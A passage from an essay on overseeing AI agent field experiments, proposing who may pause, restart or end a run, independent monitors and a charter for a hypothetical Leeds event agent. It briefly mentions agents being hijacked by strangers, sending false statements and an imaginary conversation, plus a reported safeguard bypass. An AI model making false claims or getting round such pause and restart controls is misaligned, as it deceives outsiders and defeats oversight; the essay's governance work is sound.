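Letting any outsider pause the whole run would invite abuse. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in one year, and strangers repeatedly tried to hijack MJ Rathbun. When someone objects, a reasonable compromise is for the agent to stop contacting them and for somebody who can pause the run to read the objection within a few hours. Guido van Rossum's one-word reply to AI Village, "Stop", would have been enough to trigger both steps.

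### Separating the three powers

Laboratories that handle dangerous equipment already make stopping easier than restarting. At SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, any worker who sees an imminent danger may stop the work, and colleagues must comply even if they think there is no hazard. SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) requires five signatures to restart the work. The department head and two safety officials must accept the new precautions, a director must authorise the work, and the building manager must release it. Anyone involved can appeal against the restart. A supervisor can resolve lesser problems and let work resume.

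Requiring five signatures to restart an agent that sells tickets would be excessive, but it still makes sense to make restarting harder than pausing. A needless pause usually delays the experimenter by a few hours, while a needless restart exposes outsiders to a problem that somebody has already noticed. The Leeds plan could therefore let either reviewer pause the run alone, but require the experimenter and an independent monitor to agree before it resumes.

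Whoever paused the run shouldn't restart it alone. During the pause, colleagues who want their experiment back may press that person to restart it. The person may also know only part of what happened, as OpenAI's leaders did when they restarted their evaluations. A second person might ask whether anyone else has noticed anything similar.

An independent monitor, either a person or a group, should advise on whether to end a run, much as a clinical trial's committee does. The experimenter has signed for the hall and would have to refund the tickets, so it is reasonable for them to make the final decision. But advice is easy to ignore, so if the monitor recommends ending the run and the experimenter disagrees, the run should stay paused until they settle it. This gives the monitor real power over the agent without making them responsible for the experimenter's debts. A stubborn monitor could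 still end a four-week run by refusing to agree, so the charter should name a second outsider to whom either side can appeal.

A more cautious design would let junior staff only recommend a pause. Perez describes a California rule for oil refineries under which any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. This rule suits a refinery because a badly timed shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Pausing an agent that writes emails is much safer, provided a person takes over anything urgent.

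People who can pause a run also have to know that they are allowed to. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but an experimenter could easily have each reviewer practise pausing the agent.

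Permission to pause a run is less useful if using it damages someone's career. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. A doctoral student who pauses a supervisor's experiment needs the same protection.

### Objections to independent oversight

Cost is the most obvious objection to oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that human oversight can be expensive and can undermine agents' main attraction, that they work by themselves. Partnership on AI says that automatic monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

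A small study may need only one outside monitor. The US National Institutes of Health matches oversight to a study's size and risk, according to its *Data & Safety Monitoring*. Small, lower-risk early trials typically use a single independent safety monitor, who must have relevant expertise and no professional or financial conflict of interest. For the Leeds run, this could be someone who organises events in another city. At half an hour a day for 20 working days, the job would take ten hours. The monitor would not steer the agent, so the agent would act autonomously until something went wrong.

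Delay is a more serious problem for committees. Even the CAST board took weeks to meet after a warning. If anyone on duty can pause the run first, outsiders are not exposed to the agent while the team waits for advice, but a long pause can still ruin an event with a fixed date. The monitor should therefore have a deadline for giving advice and a deputy who can stand in.

False alarms will happen, and frequent ones deserve attention. An article in Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, includes a warning that frequent use of stop-work authority points to a larger problem, and an objection that such authority can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility" onto employees. In an agent study, an experimenter could easily release a badly tested agent and then blame a tired reviewer for not pausing it. The experimenter should remain responsible for the run even when reviewers can pause it.

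A committee may also understand neither agents nor the setting. A professor of computer science might not know that a caterer buys food days ahead, and an event organiser might not know that an agent can lose an instruction from its memory. For most pauses, knowledge of the setting matters more. Someone who knows the building can see that an email promises a lift it doesn't have, without understanding language models. Technical knowledge is important at the restart, when someone must judge whether a repair will last. The engineer can demonstrate the repair while the monitor asks how it would affect the people receiving the emails.

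The monitor will still not be fully independent, because the experimenter, like a clinical trial's sponsor, will probably choose and perhaps pay them. It would help if the experimenter could not dismiss the monitor during the run and had to publish any of the monitor's advice they rejected.

### Precedents in social science and proposals for agents

Social scientists have run field experiments for decades but offer few models for stopping one. In the World Bank's *Do Development Projects Need Stopping Rules?*, the economist David McKenzie wrote that he had never read of a development experiment that stopped because it was making poverty or schooling worse. He did not think university ethics boards raised the issue of stopping, except for medical studies. He suspected that many economics journals would view a study less favorably if it stopped early.

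McKenzie argues that formal stopping rules would suit fewer development projects than drug trials. Economists often don't know when an effect should appear, and many measure outcomes only once or twice. Even if a programme clearly works, there may be no money to offer it to everyone else. Some programmes, such as a training course people have already taken, can't be withdrawn. He still thinks some projects should have stopping rules, especially those that make repeated payments or loans.

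Most of these difficulties are smaller in an agent study, because the experimenter can read each email immediately and stop the agent before it sends another false one. McKenzie's worry about journals still applies, since a researcher who expects editors to dislike an interrupted experiment has one more reason not to interrupt it.

Medical researchers who test treatments in ordinary care have not settled whether, when and how to tell patients about monitoring if they never gave individual consent. Morain and colleagues report a workshop that raised this question and suggested that some low-risk comparisons may not need a committee. After the Reddit experiment, Jaidka and Ahmed suggested that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community beforehand. A forum moderator could then also serve as the monitor, though the moderators of r/changemyview would have refused the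 study.

The most detailed recent proposal, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is for the largest AI companies. It calls for a named person responsible for every important decision, an outside supervisor who can order a stop, and published figures on how long systems take to build and to check. Its first step is only for companies to publish who holds each power. A company can do this without waiting for its rivals, and an experimenter working alone could do it in an afternoon.

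Two searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no agent study with a standing independent board. One search covered papers since June 2025 and the other covered papers since September 2025. Neither covered news reports or the general web, so a company or university may have such a board without having written a paper about it.

### A one-page charter

NIH requires a written monitoring plan for most research on people. The plan can specify who monitors the study, the stopping rules and how often the data will be reviewed. A plan for an agent study also has to cover people outside the study and promises the agent has not yet kept. The terms below are illustrative terms for the Leeds run.

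| What to settle | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Powers | Either reviewer may pause. The monitor advises on ending. The experimenter and the monitor must both agree to a restart. |
| Access to logs | The monitor can open the sent mail, the agent's notes and the bank records without asking the experimenter. |
| Response times | A reviewer pauses the run within ten minutes of finding that it has crossed a threshold. The monitor replies within one working day. If nobody replies, the run stays paused. |
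| Notice to outsiders | Every email identifies the sender as an AI and gives an address that a person reads. Anyone who received a false statement gets a correction within a day. |
| Open promises | During a pause, the experimenter takes over the list of outstanding commitments and deals first with those due that week. |
| Restart | The experimenter shows the monitor that the risk has gone, using evidence from outside the agent's own reports. |
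| Publication | The final report lists every pause, its cause, its length and any advice that the experimenter rejected. |

The term on open promises matters because a running system may be preventing harm as well as causing it. Perez recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where firefighters shut down the locomotive of a parked train while fighting a fire on it. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and too few hand brakes were set to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Pausing an agent does far less damage, but if the agent was about to tell a speaker that the venue had changed, somebody else has to tell them.

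Restart conditions have had little attention. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and company frameworks and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Aviation is a better guide. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for the planes to return. It lifted the order in November 2020 without waiting for a completed accident investigation, but only after requiring proof that the risk had gone and specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly.

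An agent study could use the same standard. After correcting a bad memory note, the experimenter can test the agent on similar requests. A lack of incidents during the pause isn't evidence of improvement, because a paused agent can't misbehave. If nobody can find the cause, as with the imaginary conversation at Anthropic's office shop, the run can still resume without the permission that made the harm possible. For example, the agent might write drafts for a person to send.

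The team can also restore the agent's powers in stages. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government order that cited a way to bypass their safeguards. It restored access gradually after training a filter to block that method. In Leeds, a person could approve every email for the first few days after a restart, then go back to reading emails after the agent sends them.

If every pause is published, an experimenter who expects readers to count pauses as failures may avoid ordering them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the number of decisions people changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, which should not be treated as a score. They also want the record written before anyone acts on the decision, so that nobody can add an objection afterwards to make the process look better. An experimenter whose run never paused should report that too,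 along with the date someone last tested the switch.
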